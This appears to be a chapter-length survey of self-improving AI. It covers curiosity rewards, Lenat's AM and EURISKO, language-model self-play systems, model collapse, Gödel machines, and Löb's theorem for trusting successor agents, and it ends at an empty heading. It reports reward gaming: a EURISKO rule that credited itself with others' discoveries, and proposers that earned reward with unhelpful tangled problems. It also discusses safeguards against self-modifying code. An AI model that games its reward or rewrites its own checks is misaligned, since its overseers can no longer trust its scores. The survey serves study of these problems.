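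Suppose a robot can watch either of two screens, each showing 100 black or white squares a minute. One shows random noise. The other repeats a pattern, and the robot learns from it at the end of each minute, so the probability it gives to the correct colour rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.99, then 0.999. In the table, surprise is the number of bits the robot needs to encode the latest 100 squares before it learns from them. Progress is the number of bits that learning saves when encoding all the squares that screen has shown so far.

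| Minute | Noise: surprise | Noise: progress | Pattern: surprise | Pattern: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 32 | 61 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A robot rewarded for surprise does best by watching the noise for ever. If it is rewarded for progress instead, it gets nothing from the noise, so it watches the pattern until it has learned it and then has a reason to look elsewhere. Total progress over any period equals total surprise minus the number of bits still needed to encode the history at the end. This is 300 − 300 = 0 bits for the noise and about 133.6 − 0.4 = 133.2 bits for the pattern.

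Both programs must compress the same history. If the formula instead compared one minute with the next, the robot could get a reward of 100 bits by turning from the noise to a blank wall. The length must also include whatever the program has memorised, or the robot could get a reward by memorising the noise.

The reward leads a limited agent to abandon patterns that are too hard for it, because the agent cannot distinguish them from noise and moves on whenever progress stops. The digits of π, for example, look random to any simple statistical learner, although a short program computes them all. The reward also does not depend on whether the regularities are useful. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with later tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

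### The dark room

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise fails in the opposite way. If the robot could also face a blank wall, it would soon predict every square and have almost no surprise. The learnable pattern produces 133 bits of surprise before it becomes predictable, so the robot does better by never looking at it. Schmidhuber's progress reward avoids this problem too, since the robot has nothing left to learn from a wall it already predicts perfectly.

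The dark-room problem matters in neuroscience because Karl Friston's free-energy principle describes living things as minimising surprise, yet animals do not spend their lives in dark rooms. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what an organism expects. If an animal's built-in model gives only a 1% probability to being hungry, every hungry minute in the dark carries 6.6 bits of surprise. This answers the objection for animals, but only by relying on built-in expectations, which evolution supplied. A machine's designer has to supply them, and so chooses much of the machine's goal.

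### AM and EURISKO

A more ambitious program, AM, invented its own mathematical concepts. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote it for his 1976 doctoral thesis. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and judging how interesting they were. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one, and worked on the highest-scoring one.

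One of AM's rules was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to the divisors of numbers, which led it to numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three are the squares of primes. AM, which could not prove anything, went on to propose that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

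After a while, AM's new concepts became dull. Lenat concluded that rules suited to sets were a poor guide to number theory, and that the program needed to find new rules as well as new concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, therefore stored rules in the same form as concepts, so a rule could create, test and rewrite rules, including itself. In 1981 it helped Lenat design a fleet that won a national tournament of the space game Traveller. Lenat, who sifted the program's results between runs, credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

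EURISKO gave every rule a numerical worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat's 1983 paper on the program describes a new rule that quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. The rule looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could change any of EURISKO's code, including any ordinary safeguard, Lenat moved a small part of the program out of their reach. Another rule recommended deleting all the rules that the machine had written. That rule was among the first that EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

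In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown revised the explanation of AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and created new concepts by making small changes to the programs' text. One of these programs tests whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and that the rest of the lists are equal. If a change deletes the check on the first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which leads easily to the idea of number. Lisp grew out of mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produce something mathematically meaningful. As AM's definitions grew longer, random changes more often produced nonsense.

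On this account, much of AM's apparent insight came from the language Lenat had chosen for it. When EURISKO's rules were written as large blocks of code, they rarely worked after being changed, and Lenat had to split them into many small parts before the method worked again. People also helped by recognising which of AM's concepts were worth naming.

### Absolute Zero

In 1997 Schmidhuber built a system in which two programs proposed experiments to each other and bet on the results, so that each gained by finding regularities the other had missed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied a similar idea to language models. A single model both sets the problems and solves them:

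1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input, for example a program that reverses a list and drops the first item, with the input 3, 1, 2.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects the task if the program fails, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Here the output is 1, 3.
3. The model tries to work out the output from the program and the input. In other tasks it must find an input that gives a known output, or write the program from examples.
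4. Python checks the answers, and training makes well-rewarded proposals and answers more likely.

A correct answer receives a reward of 1. If the model solves a proposed task in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposal receives 1 − *s*, except that it receives 0 when *s* is 0. With eight attempts, the proposal receives 0.75 if the model solves the task twice, 0.25 if it solves it six times, and 0 if it solves it every time or never.

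If each of the eight attempts succeeds with probability *p*, this formula gives an average reward of (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is highest when *p* is about 0.26. A single success in eight earns the most, 0.875, but tasks that are barely possible often go unsolved in all eight attempts and earn nothing. With 100 attempts, the best value of *p* would be about 0.045, so the number of attempts also determines how hard the tasks become.

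Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had learned from human-written problems. The mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although every training task was about code. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and the researchers chose the three kinds of task, the checker and both rewards. Of the four choices, the model picked its tasks but not its goal or its measure of success. Training it to pick tasks well also contributed little. When a 7-billion-parameter model still proposed tasks but was trained only to solve them, its average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4.

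### R-Zero and the majority vote

Most subjects have no interpreter to check the answers, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. If a fraction *s* of the answers agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions. Before the penalty, the reward is therefore 1 when five of the ten answers agree with the label and 0.4 when eight do.

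After each of three rounds, the researchers compared 200 labels with answers from GPT-4o, which they assumed were always correct. Label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions were getting harder, since the Solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. R-Zero trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree, but this helps only in part. It removes questions with less agreement, whose labels are the least reliable, but also easy questions with more agreement, whose labels are likely to be the most reliable.

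Training produced large gains at first despite wrong labels. A 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round.

### Whether the gains continue

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separately tested two possible causes of such declines, the rule that admits tasks to training and the reward for answering them. Their model started at 14% accuracy in predicting what Python programs would print. When training admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 1% in every version, including those with rewards based on Python's output.

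Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. A proposer that used Python's output sped this up, because it wrote clean, simple tasks on which agreement was easy. A solver rewarded for matching Python's output also failed, but because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than reward. But the filter is an outside check by Python, so the experiment does not show that self-chosen tasks can work without outside checks. In a simpler language whose programs always give one definite output, solvers given a correct reward stayed near their starting accuracy even without the filter, while those rewarded for agreement got worse.

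Two systems from 2026 have kept improving for much longer than R-Zero. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge that scores answers and learns alongside the Challenger and the Solver. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so it learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver trains to answer questions. Similarly, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt.

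The second assumption was wrong at first. An outside model preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of comparisons in the first round, but in 70–80% later. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter model improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and another earlier method peaked in the second round. The model's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on questions with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones.

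J-Zero also has "zero data" in its title, but its judge began as a model that others had already trained to score answers. With the judge frozen, the system still gained 7.8 points on checkable questions, compared with 9.5 when the judge also learned, and 6.8 points on open-ended questions, compared with 11.2. The judge's learning also accounts for the improvement after the first few rounds.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run. The system started with 3,323 mathematical statements and tried to prove them in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each unproved statement, one copy of a model wrote an easier related statement, a second tried to prove both, and a third scored the new statement for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the original statements than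 a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and trained on its successes.

The experiments that removed parts of the system are more informative. Without the third copy, the problem-writer increasingly produced long, tangled statements, more than 80% of which had conclusions of the form "A or B". These earned rewards because they were hard but provable, yet they did little to improve the solver. Even so, the projected final success rate fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%. But when the third copy was removed and the problem-writer was not given the unproved statements, its problems gave no advantage over ordinary training on the original statements.

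| System | Source of the tasks | Check on the answers | How long scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | The model | Its own majority vote | One to three rounds |
| J-Zero | The model | A judge that others had trained, then updated | At least ten rounds |
| Self-guided self-play | The model, from given statements | Lean | 200 rounds |

The rounds differ in length, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Image-based training may keep improving scores for longer than R-Zero did, as *MM-Zero* (2026) reports scores still rising in the fifth round. However, the two longest runs relied on something from outside the loop. One used a previously trained judge, and the other used supplied statements and a proof checker. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) also cites several studies in which other abilities declined while the target score rose.

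### Training on one's own output

Even a learner that makes no mistakes loses information if it trains only on samples of its own output. The simplest case is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Draw *n* numbers *x*ᵢ from it, compute their average *m*, and fit a new curve with mean *m* and variance Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)²/*n*. To find how wide the new curve is on average, start from the identity

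Σ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*)² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)² + *n*(*m* − *μ*)².

The left side averages *nσ*². The variance of *m* is *σ*²/*n*, so the last term averages *σ*². That leaves (*n* − 1)*σ*² for the middle term, and dividing by *n* gives an expected variance of *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*).

If each generation draws *n* new numbers from the latest curve and fits another curve to them, the expected variance after *t* generations is *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ. With *n* = 100, the expected variance halves after about 69 generations. In a typical run the variance shrinks about twice as fast, because a few unusually wide curves raise the average. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when estimating the variance keeps the average constant, but the typical curve still loses about 1% of its variance per generation.

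Rare events disappear first. Once the variance has halved, values more than three original standard deviations from the mean are over 100 times rarer.

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in language models, which they named model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text written by the one before. Given the start of a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every generation's training set, the models deteriorated only slightly.

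Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the experiment discarded data that real developers would keep. They trained each generation on the original data plus everything earlier generations had produced. The error then stayed below a fixed limit in a simple mathematical model, and the language and image models in their experiments also avoided collapse.

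The bell curve shows why. If generation *t* fits its curve to all *tn* numbers collected so far, the expected variance shrinks by a fraction 1/(*nt*²) in that generation instead of 1/*n*. These losses shrink so quickly that their total is limited. With *n* = 100, the expected variance never falls below 98.4% of the original, even though the original 100 numbers' share of the data approaches zero.

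Keeping the original data prevents runaway collapse, but generated data is still not as good as real data. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a very small share of generated data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The two findings are compatible because a model's error can stay below a limit without falling as the training set grows.

Self-play differs from both experiments because it filters the output before training on it. When Python rejects a wrong answer, the model gets information that was not in its own samples. Filtering can still narrow what a model produces. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which self-improvement made a model's first answers more accurate but made its answers less varied and worsened its performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

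## Self-modification justified by proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a system that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. By contrast, a model that trains on its own output changes its weights first, and later test scores show whether the change helped. The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 incompleteness theorem relies on formulas that refer to themselves.

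### Solver, axioms, searcher and switch

The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver can be any program that does something useful, such as a reinforcement learner that steers a robot. The searcher looks for rewrites of the software, including its own code, and for proofs that they are worthwhile. It reasons from six kinds of axiom:

- Hardware axioms define how each step of computation changes the machine's memory.
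- Reward axioms define what earns reward and what each operation costs. One of them might add 3 to the total whenever a certain input reads 11.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine. They can be as weak as "some computable process generates the inputs".
- Mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory, including the software, at the first step.
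- Utility axioms define the goal.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. They can add a line to a proof only by fetching an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what a part of memory currently contains, so they cannot write an invalid proof. Recording memory lets the machine use its observations and the results of programs it has already run. Running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does. The recording instruction has no effect if reading the memory would change its contents.

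The switch is a small routine that checks the last line of each proof. If the line has the required form, the routine changes a bit called *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits until the time named in the proof, and starts the program that carries out the rewrite. That program can change everything except what the hardware controls, such as the clock.

The initial-state axioms are part of the software they describe. The machine avoids circularity as a quine does, by generating axioms such as "bits 7 to 9 were 010 at step 1" when a proof needs them. The axioms describe only the first step and the rule for getting from each step to the next, so nobody has to know in advance what the machine will eventually do.

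### The target theorem

In the standard version, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step *t* to the end of its life at step *T*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*].

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r* is the reward at each step, and E stands for the expected value. To install a rewrite at time *t*₁, the machine must prove this target theorem:

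*u*[*s*(*t*₁) with *switchbit* = 1, *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) with *switchbit* = 0, *Env*(*t*₁)].

The left side is the utility of switching, and the right side is the utility of carrying on as before, which includes searching for other rewrites and installing any that qualify.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that whenever the machine installs a rewrite, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows almost immediately from the target theorem, which the machine must prove before it installs the rewrite. The target theorem compares the utility of installing the rewrite now with the utility of waiting, which includes the reward from any later rewrite. If a later rewrite were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false, and a machine with true axioms could not have proved it.

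Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough. Consistent axioms can still be false. For instance, they might misstate how fast the hardware runs, and a machine can derive a false target theorem from such axioms.

The machine also doesn't need a separate level to improve its improver, or a further level to improve that one. Utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile already accounts for every later rewrite it leads to. This simplifies the design but makes the proofs harder. If the new software will also modify itself based on proofs, the old software has to prove that those proofs can be trusted, which Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, may prevent.

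The "globally optimal" guarantee is relative to the utility function, axioms, hardware and searcher that the machine started with, so the machine may not find the best possible program. *The New AI* describes the guarantee as meaning that no alternative the search could still find is "worth waiting for".

### When to switch and when to keep searching

Suppose a machine runs for 10,000 steps and earns one point for each task it finishes. Each task takes 10 steps, 8 for the solver and 2 for the searcher. At step 2,000 the machine evaluates a rewrite that would delete the searcher and so shorten each task to 8 steps. Installing the rewrite would take 200 steps, during which the machine would do no tasks.

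If the search would find nothing else, carrying on earns 8,000/10 = 800 points and switching earns 7,800/8 = 975, a net gain of 175. The extra speed adds 200 points and installation takes away 25. With *n* steps left, the net gain is *n*/40 − 25, so the rewrite is not worth installing in the last 1,000 steps.

Now suppose that at step 4,000 the searcher would find a rewrite that lets the machine finish a task every 5 steps and also takes 200 steps to install. If the machine waits for it, it earns 200 points up to step 4,000 and 5,800/5 = 1,160 after the installation, for a total of 1,360. The target theorem for deleting the searcher is then false, and the machine should keep searching.

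If the five-step rewrite arrived at step *s* instead, waiting would earn 1,760 − *s*/10 points, which is more than 975 if *s* is below 7,850. If the rewrite has probability *q* of arriving at step 4,000 and otherwise never arrives, waiting earns 800 + 560*q* points on average, so the machine should keep searching if *q* is above about 31%.

A different eight-step rewrite might speed up the solver but not the searcher. The table compares the points earned after step 2,000.

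| Choice at step 2,000 | Search finds nothing more | Search would find the five-step rewrite at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | 800 | 1,360 |
| Install the rewrite that deletes the searcher | 975 | 975 |
| Install the rewrite that keeps the searcher | 975 | 1,370 |

The rewrite that keeps the searcher is much easier to justify. Its only drawback is that installing it delays the search by 200 steps, so it loses points only if the five-step rewrite was due within the next 1,600 steps. If installation took one step, that window would shrink to 8 steps, and the machine could prove the target theorem while knowing almost nothing about what its search will find. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about doubling the speed of one subroutine with negligible overhead. The machine has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, but it does not have to calculate either side.

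In *2006*, an essay on the history and future of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) extends the guarantee even to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. Deleting the searcher can be right even when further searching would eventually find a better program. If the five-step rewrite would not turn up until step 9,000, the machine does best to delete its searcher at step 2,000 and earn 975 points, although the five-step program would have earned 1,560 if it had been available at step 2,000.

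### Objections and replies

Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem imply that some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, so a Gödel machine will not make them. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only finitely many events. That is correct, though finite problems can still be too large to solve. Schmidhuber also replies that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This is wrong, because people regularly improve software by trying a change and measuring the result. A Gödel machine would have to reject most of those improvements.

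Even when a proof exists, the searcher may take far too long to find it. The searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the technique's length. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a 20-instruction technique gets a share of about 1 in 10²⁰. If that technique needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber describes this search as having an optimal order of complexity, which is correct because the factor of 10²⁰ stays the same however hard the proof is. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher would first have to prove that this was worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore leaves open the practical question of which useful theorems a builder should supply at the start so that the machine does not have to prove them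 from scratch.

A further difficulty is that proofs about the real world need axioms about the environment. Weak axioms, such as "the world is computable", are probably true but allow few useful conclusions, while stronger ones allow more but are more likely to be wrong. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can include probability theory, and that researchers already prove theorems about learning methods in random environments. Small rewrites may also need only short proofs. For example, if the fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour, an agent can prove that it should set off now without first working out the best route, but the proof still needs an axiom about when the shops close.

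The calculation in the example assumed that a new task is always waiting. If tasks instead arrive once every 10 steps and expire unless the machine starts them at once, the faster solver just spends the time it saves waiting. The machine would lose 20 tasks during the installation and never make them up, even though every step of its proof was valid.

Observation does not reliably correct errors in the axioms. Suppose an axiom implies that some part of memory never contains a 1, and the machine then records a 1 there. The proof now contains a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber suggests treating the hardware and the environment as probabilistic, so that a surprising observation is unlikely rather than contradictory. This helps, but someone still has to supply suitable probabilities.

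The utility function also has to be right from the start. Critics asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one with huge rewards. It can do so only if it first proves that the replacement is better according to the present function. The same rule also protects a faulty function. If the programmer forgot to count electricity, the machine has no reason to start counting it, even if it could show that the programmer would want it to.

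### Attempts to build one

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), the computer scientist Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber reported on work towards a full implementation and found three main difficulties in the original specification. Its utility function, which adds up rewards step by step, was awkward to program. The target theorem included the switch bit but not the program that the bit would start. It was also unclear how the machine's memory should represent the environment, the rewards and the length of its life.

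They solved this by having the machine reason about continuations, which are explicit records of what a program will do next. The revised target theorem compares the utility of two continuations. One waits until time *t* and runs the rewrite, and the other returns to ordinary solving and searching. The current utility function evaluates both. If the rewritten machine's utility function were used instead, a rewrite could score well by changing the goal.

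The new version also lets the machine start from a candidate rewrite, such as a standard technique for making code faster. On a copy of itself, it runs both continuations, with and without the rewrite, until it can show which is better or runs out of time. The original method starts from the axioms and tries to derive a target theorem. The two methods can be combined.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe adding such a searcher to an existing program as "always harmless". They argue that although it might use half the processing time, a computer twice as fast would make up for that. But the faster computer could instead run the original program at double speed. They also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program, so the addition is harmless only if the goal and the axioms are right.

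Two years later Steunebrink described the state of the project in an interview published as *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He considered the problem of self-inspection solved. A system called Sleight let running programs read and change their own code, their variables and the record of what they were doing. It divided its work into tiny blocks and could stop between any two of them to inspect itself, which gave it about 50 million chances per second on an ordinary desktop computer. Instead of 3-Lisp's endless tower of interpreters, Sleight had one interpreter and a stack of saved states, which Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". A program could disable itself but could not crash the system underneath.

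The proving half was much less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside Sleight could reason about them. Nobody yet knew how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that had limited resources and contained the prover itself, since provers are usually designed to reason about things that do not change. Steunebrink also doubted that anyone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait for it to become intelligent, and was also working on systems that people would test and correct while the systems grew.

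According to Zhang and colleagues, today's self-improving systems use statistical estimates and tests instead of proof. These systems include the Darwin Gödel Machine, although it is named after the proof-based Gödel machine.

### What better theorem provers change

The 2006 version of *Gödel Machines* includes the objection that AI systems could not prove non-trivial theorems without human help. Schmidhuber could answer only that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, increasingly relied on automated search. The objection is much weaker now that AI systems write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. The optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so a builder could replace the three-million-year search with a language model that proposes proofs. The model would not have to be reliable, because the checker would reject invalid proofs.

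Finding proofs was only one of the difficulties. A target theorem is about a particular machine at a particular future time, and the machine has to prove it before that time arrives. The axioms must also describe the world in which the machine operates. A theorem about prime numbers, by contrast, has a fixed statement, and its truth does not depend on any computer or future event. A proof checker can confirm that a target theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms' assumptions about the world are true, such as the assumption that the machine will keep receiving tasks.

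Proofs that programs work correctly fall in between. The theorem prover Milawa is a real but narrow case of self-modification justified by proof. It can replace its proof checker with a more powerful one once it has proved that the new checker accepts only statements that the original could also have proved. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) presents evidence for the prover's soundness that extends down to the machine code that runs it. This result depends on an accurate description of the processor but needs no axioms about the outside world. It does not concern reward, and a sound prover can still be too slow to be useful.

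Better provers could make one kind of Gödel machine rewrite practical, the kind that produces exactly the same outputs in fewer steps. Justifying such a rewrite requires little knowledge of the environment beyond the fact that finishing sooner does no harm. An agent could speed up much of its scaffold this way, and perhaps the code that runs its language model.

Retraining the model is different because new weights are meant to produce different answers. Whether those answers are better depends on what people will ask and need, and nobody has axioms for that. A proof could still establish something narrower, such as that the new model never exceeds a memory limit, but the machine would need other evidence that the new answers were better.

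## Trust in one's own reasoning and in successors

When a machine that acts only on proofs builds a successor that works the same way, it cannot check the successor's future proofs one by one, because nobody has found them yet. It has to prove in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true.

Suppose the heating controller may take any action once it has proved that the action will not let the pipes freeze. If it finds no proof, it runs the heater at full power, which its builder has shown to be safe. The controller could replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule, but installing the replacement is also an action, so it needs a proof. Working out what the replacement would do in every situation would take all the computation that the replacement was supposed to do.

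Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced their paper and described "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of highly similar agents and so create a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates a condition from the 2013 paper called the Vingean principle, which requires any result about tiling to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and so must reason about it more abstractly.

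### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal theory, meaning a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for arithmetic. A proof in *T* is a string of symbols. One can encode it as a number, which turns checking a proof into a calculation. *T* can therefore express the statement "*T* proves *P*", written □*P*. The symbol □ is called the provability predicate, and it obeys three rules:

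- If *T* proves *P*, then *T* also proves □*P*, because it can check the proof.
- *T* proves that if □(*P* → *Q*) and □*P*, then □*Q*. The arrow means "if … then".
- *T* proves that if □*P*, then □□*P*. This is the first rule, proved inside *T*.

The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any property *F* that *T* can express, there is a sentence *S* such that *T* proves "*S* is true if and only if *S* has property *F*". The construction works like a quine. It starts with the formula "the result of filling the blank in *x* with *x*'s own text has property *F*", where *x* is the blank, and fills the blank with the formula's own text. The resulting sentence is about the outcome of a substitution, and that outcome is the sentence itself.

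In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. Anyone who relies on *T* will accept the sentence "if *T* proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", but *T* can prove that sentence only if it also proves the conjecture.

To prove Löb's theorem, assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *S* that *T* proves equivalent to □*S* → *P*, or "if *T* proves this sentence, then *P*". *T* can then reason as follows:

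1. Suppose □*S*. Since *S* implies □*S* → *P*, the first two rules give □(□*S* → *P*).
2. The third rule gives □□*S*.
3. By the second rule, lines 1 and 2 give □*P*.
4. By the assumption, □*P* gives *P*.
5. So □*S* → *P*. This is equivalent to *S*, so *T* has now proved *S*.
6. By the first rule, *T* also proves □*S*.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give *P*.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case in which *P* is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "*T* does not prove 0 = 1", which means that *T* is consistent. If *T* proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

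Löb's theorem can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One program searches for a proof, no longer than a limit *k*, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When it meets a copy of itself, a proof within the limit that both will cooperate would make both cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists for every large enough *k*, so the copies cooperate.

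### The Löbian obstacle

To install its replacement, the controller needs *T* to prove four lines:

1. Whatever action *a* the replacement takes, either *a* is "full power" or □("*a* is safe").
2. Full power is safe.
3. For every action *a*, if □("*a* is safe"), then *a* is safe.
4. Therefore every action the replacement takes is safe.

Line 1 follows from the replacement's program and line 2 from the builder's proof. The argument fails at line 3. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proved line 3, it would also prove that every action is safe, including switching the heater off for the whole winter. If *T* could prove □*P* → *P* for every sentence *P*, and so its own soundness, it would prove 0 = 1 and therefore every sentence.

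This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if *T* is sound and the replacement is safe. The controller can check any single proof it sees and reach the conclusion directly, so it fails only when it has to approve proofs before seeing them.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) derive the obstacle for agents that compare expected utilities. In their design, an untrusted program suggests an action with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default, and a verifier checks the proof. If *T* could justify a successor of the same design through its own soundness, it would also prove that the default is the worst action available. They note that Gödel machines face the same obstacle.

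### Counting down

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary set theory, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. *T*₂ adds the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. A controller that uses *T*₇ can prove line 3 for a replacement that uses *T*₆, because *T*₇ has the axiom that whatever *T*₆ proves is true.

That replacement can approve one that uses *T*₅, which can approve one that uses *T*₄, and so on. After seven replacements, or a week if it replaces itself every night, the controller uses *T*₀ and cannot justify another replacement in this way.

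Starting from a higher level only postpones the point at which rewriting must stop. A theory that combines all of *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on can approve a successor at any level, so the builder does not have to fix the number of rewrites in advance. But once the controller has picked a level, say a million, each further rewrite lowers it until no more are possible. Each successor also uses a weaker theory than the one before, which is an odd result for self-improvement.

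### Keeping the same theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also discusses parametric polymorphism, which uses a number *κ* whose value the axioms leave open. In a simple version, the theory has an extra axiom for each statement *P*(*x*) about a number *x*: "if *κ* is above 0 and this theory proves *P*(*κ*), then *P*(*κ* − 1)". The diagonal lemma lets each axiom refer to the theory that contains it.

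Suppose each controller must prove that the pipes will stay unfrozen for the next *κ* nights. The replacement takes over tomorrow and will act only on proofs that the pipes are safe for *κ* nights from then. If *κ* is above 0, today's controller can conclude that they are safe for *κ* − 1 nights from tomorrow. With a direct proof that they are safe tonight, it has covered all *κ* nights from now. If *κ* is 0, there is nothing to prove. The controller can therefore approve a replacement that uses exactly the same theory, and every later controller can do the same.

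The extra axioms are true whatever *κ* is. For *κ* = 0 they require nothing. If they are true for *κ* = *n*, then everything the theory proves is true for *κ* = *n*, which makes the axioms true for *κ* = *n* + 1. Someone outside the system can conclude that the pipes never freeze, but the controller can prove this only for *κ* nights. It cannot prove that *κ* is above 0, so if the replacement proves an ordinary theorem about prime numbers, the controller can conclude only that the theorem is true if *κ* is above 0.

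Fallenstein and Soares describe another method, which uses an infinite series of sound theories. Each theory can prove that the *next* one is trustworthy, so an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. The trust covers only statements that something is true at every time, where a computer could check any given time. "The pipes are never frozen" qualifies, but "someone will replace the pipes one day" does not.

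*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that an agent can achieve basic tiling by proving only that there will be safety proofs in the future, not safety itself. In the example, this means accepting line 1 and never trying to prove line 3. The theorem prover Milawa justifies a new proof checker in the same way. This approach avoids Löb's theorem, but whoever chose *T* must make the step from "provably safe" to "safe".

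### The procrastination paradox

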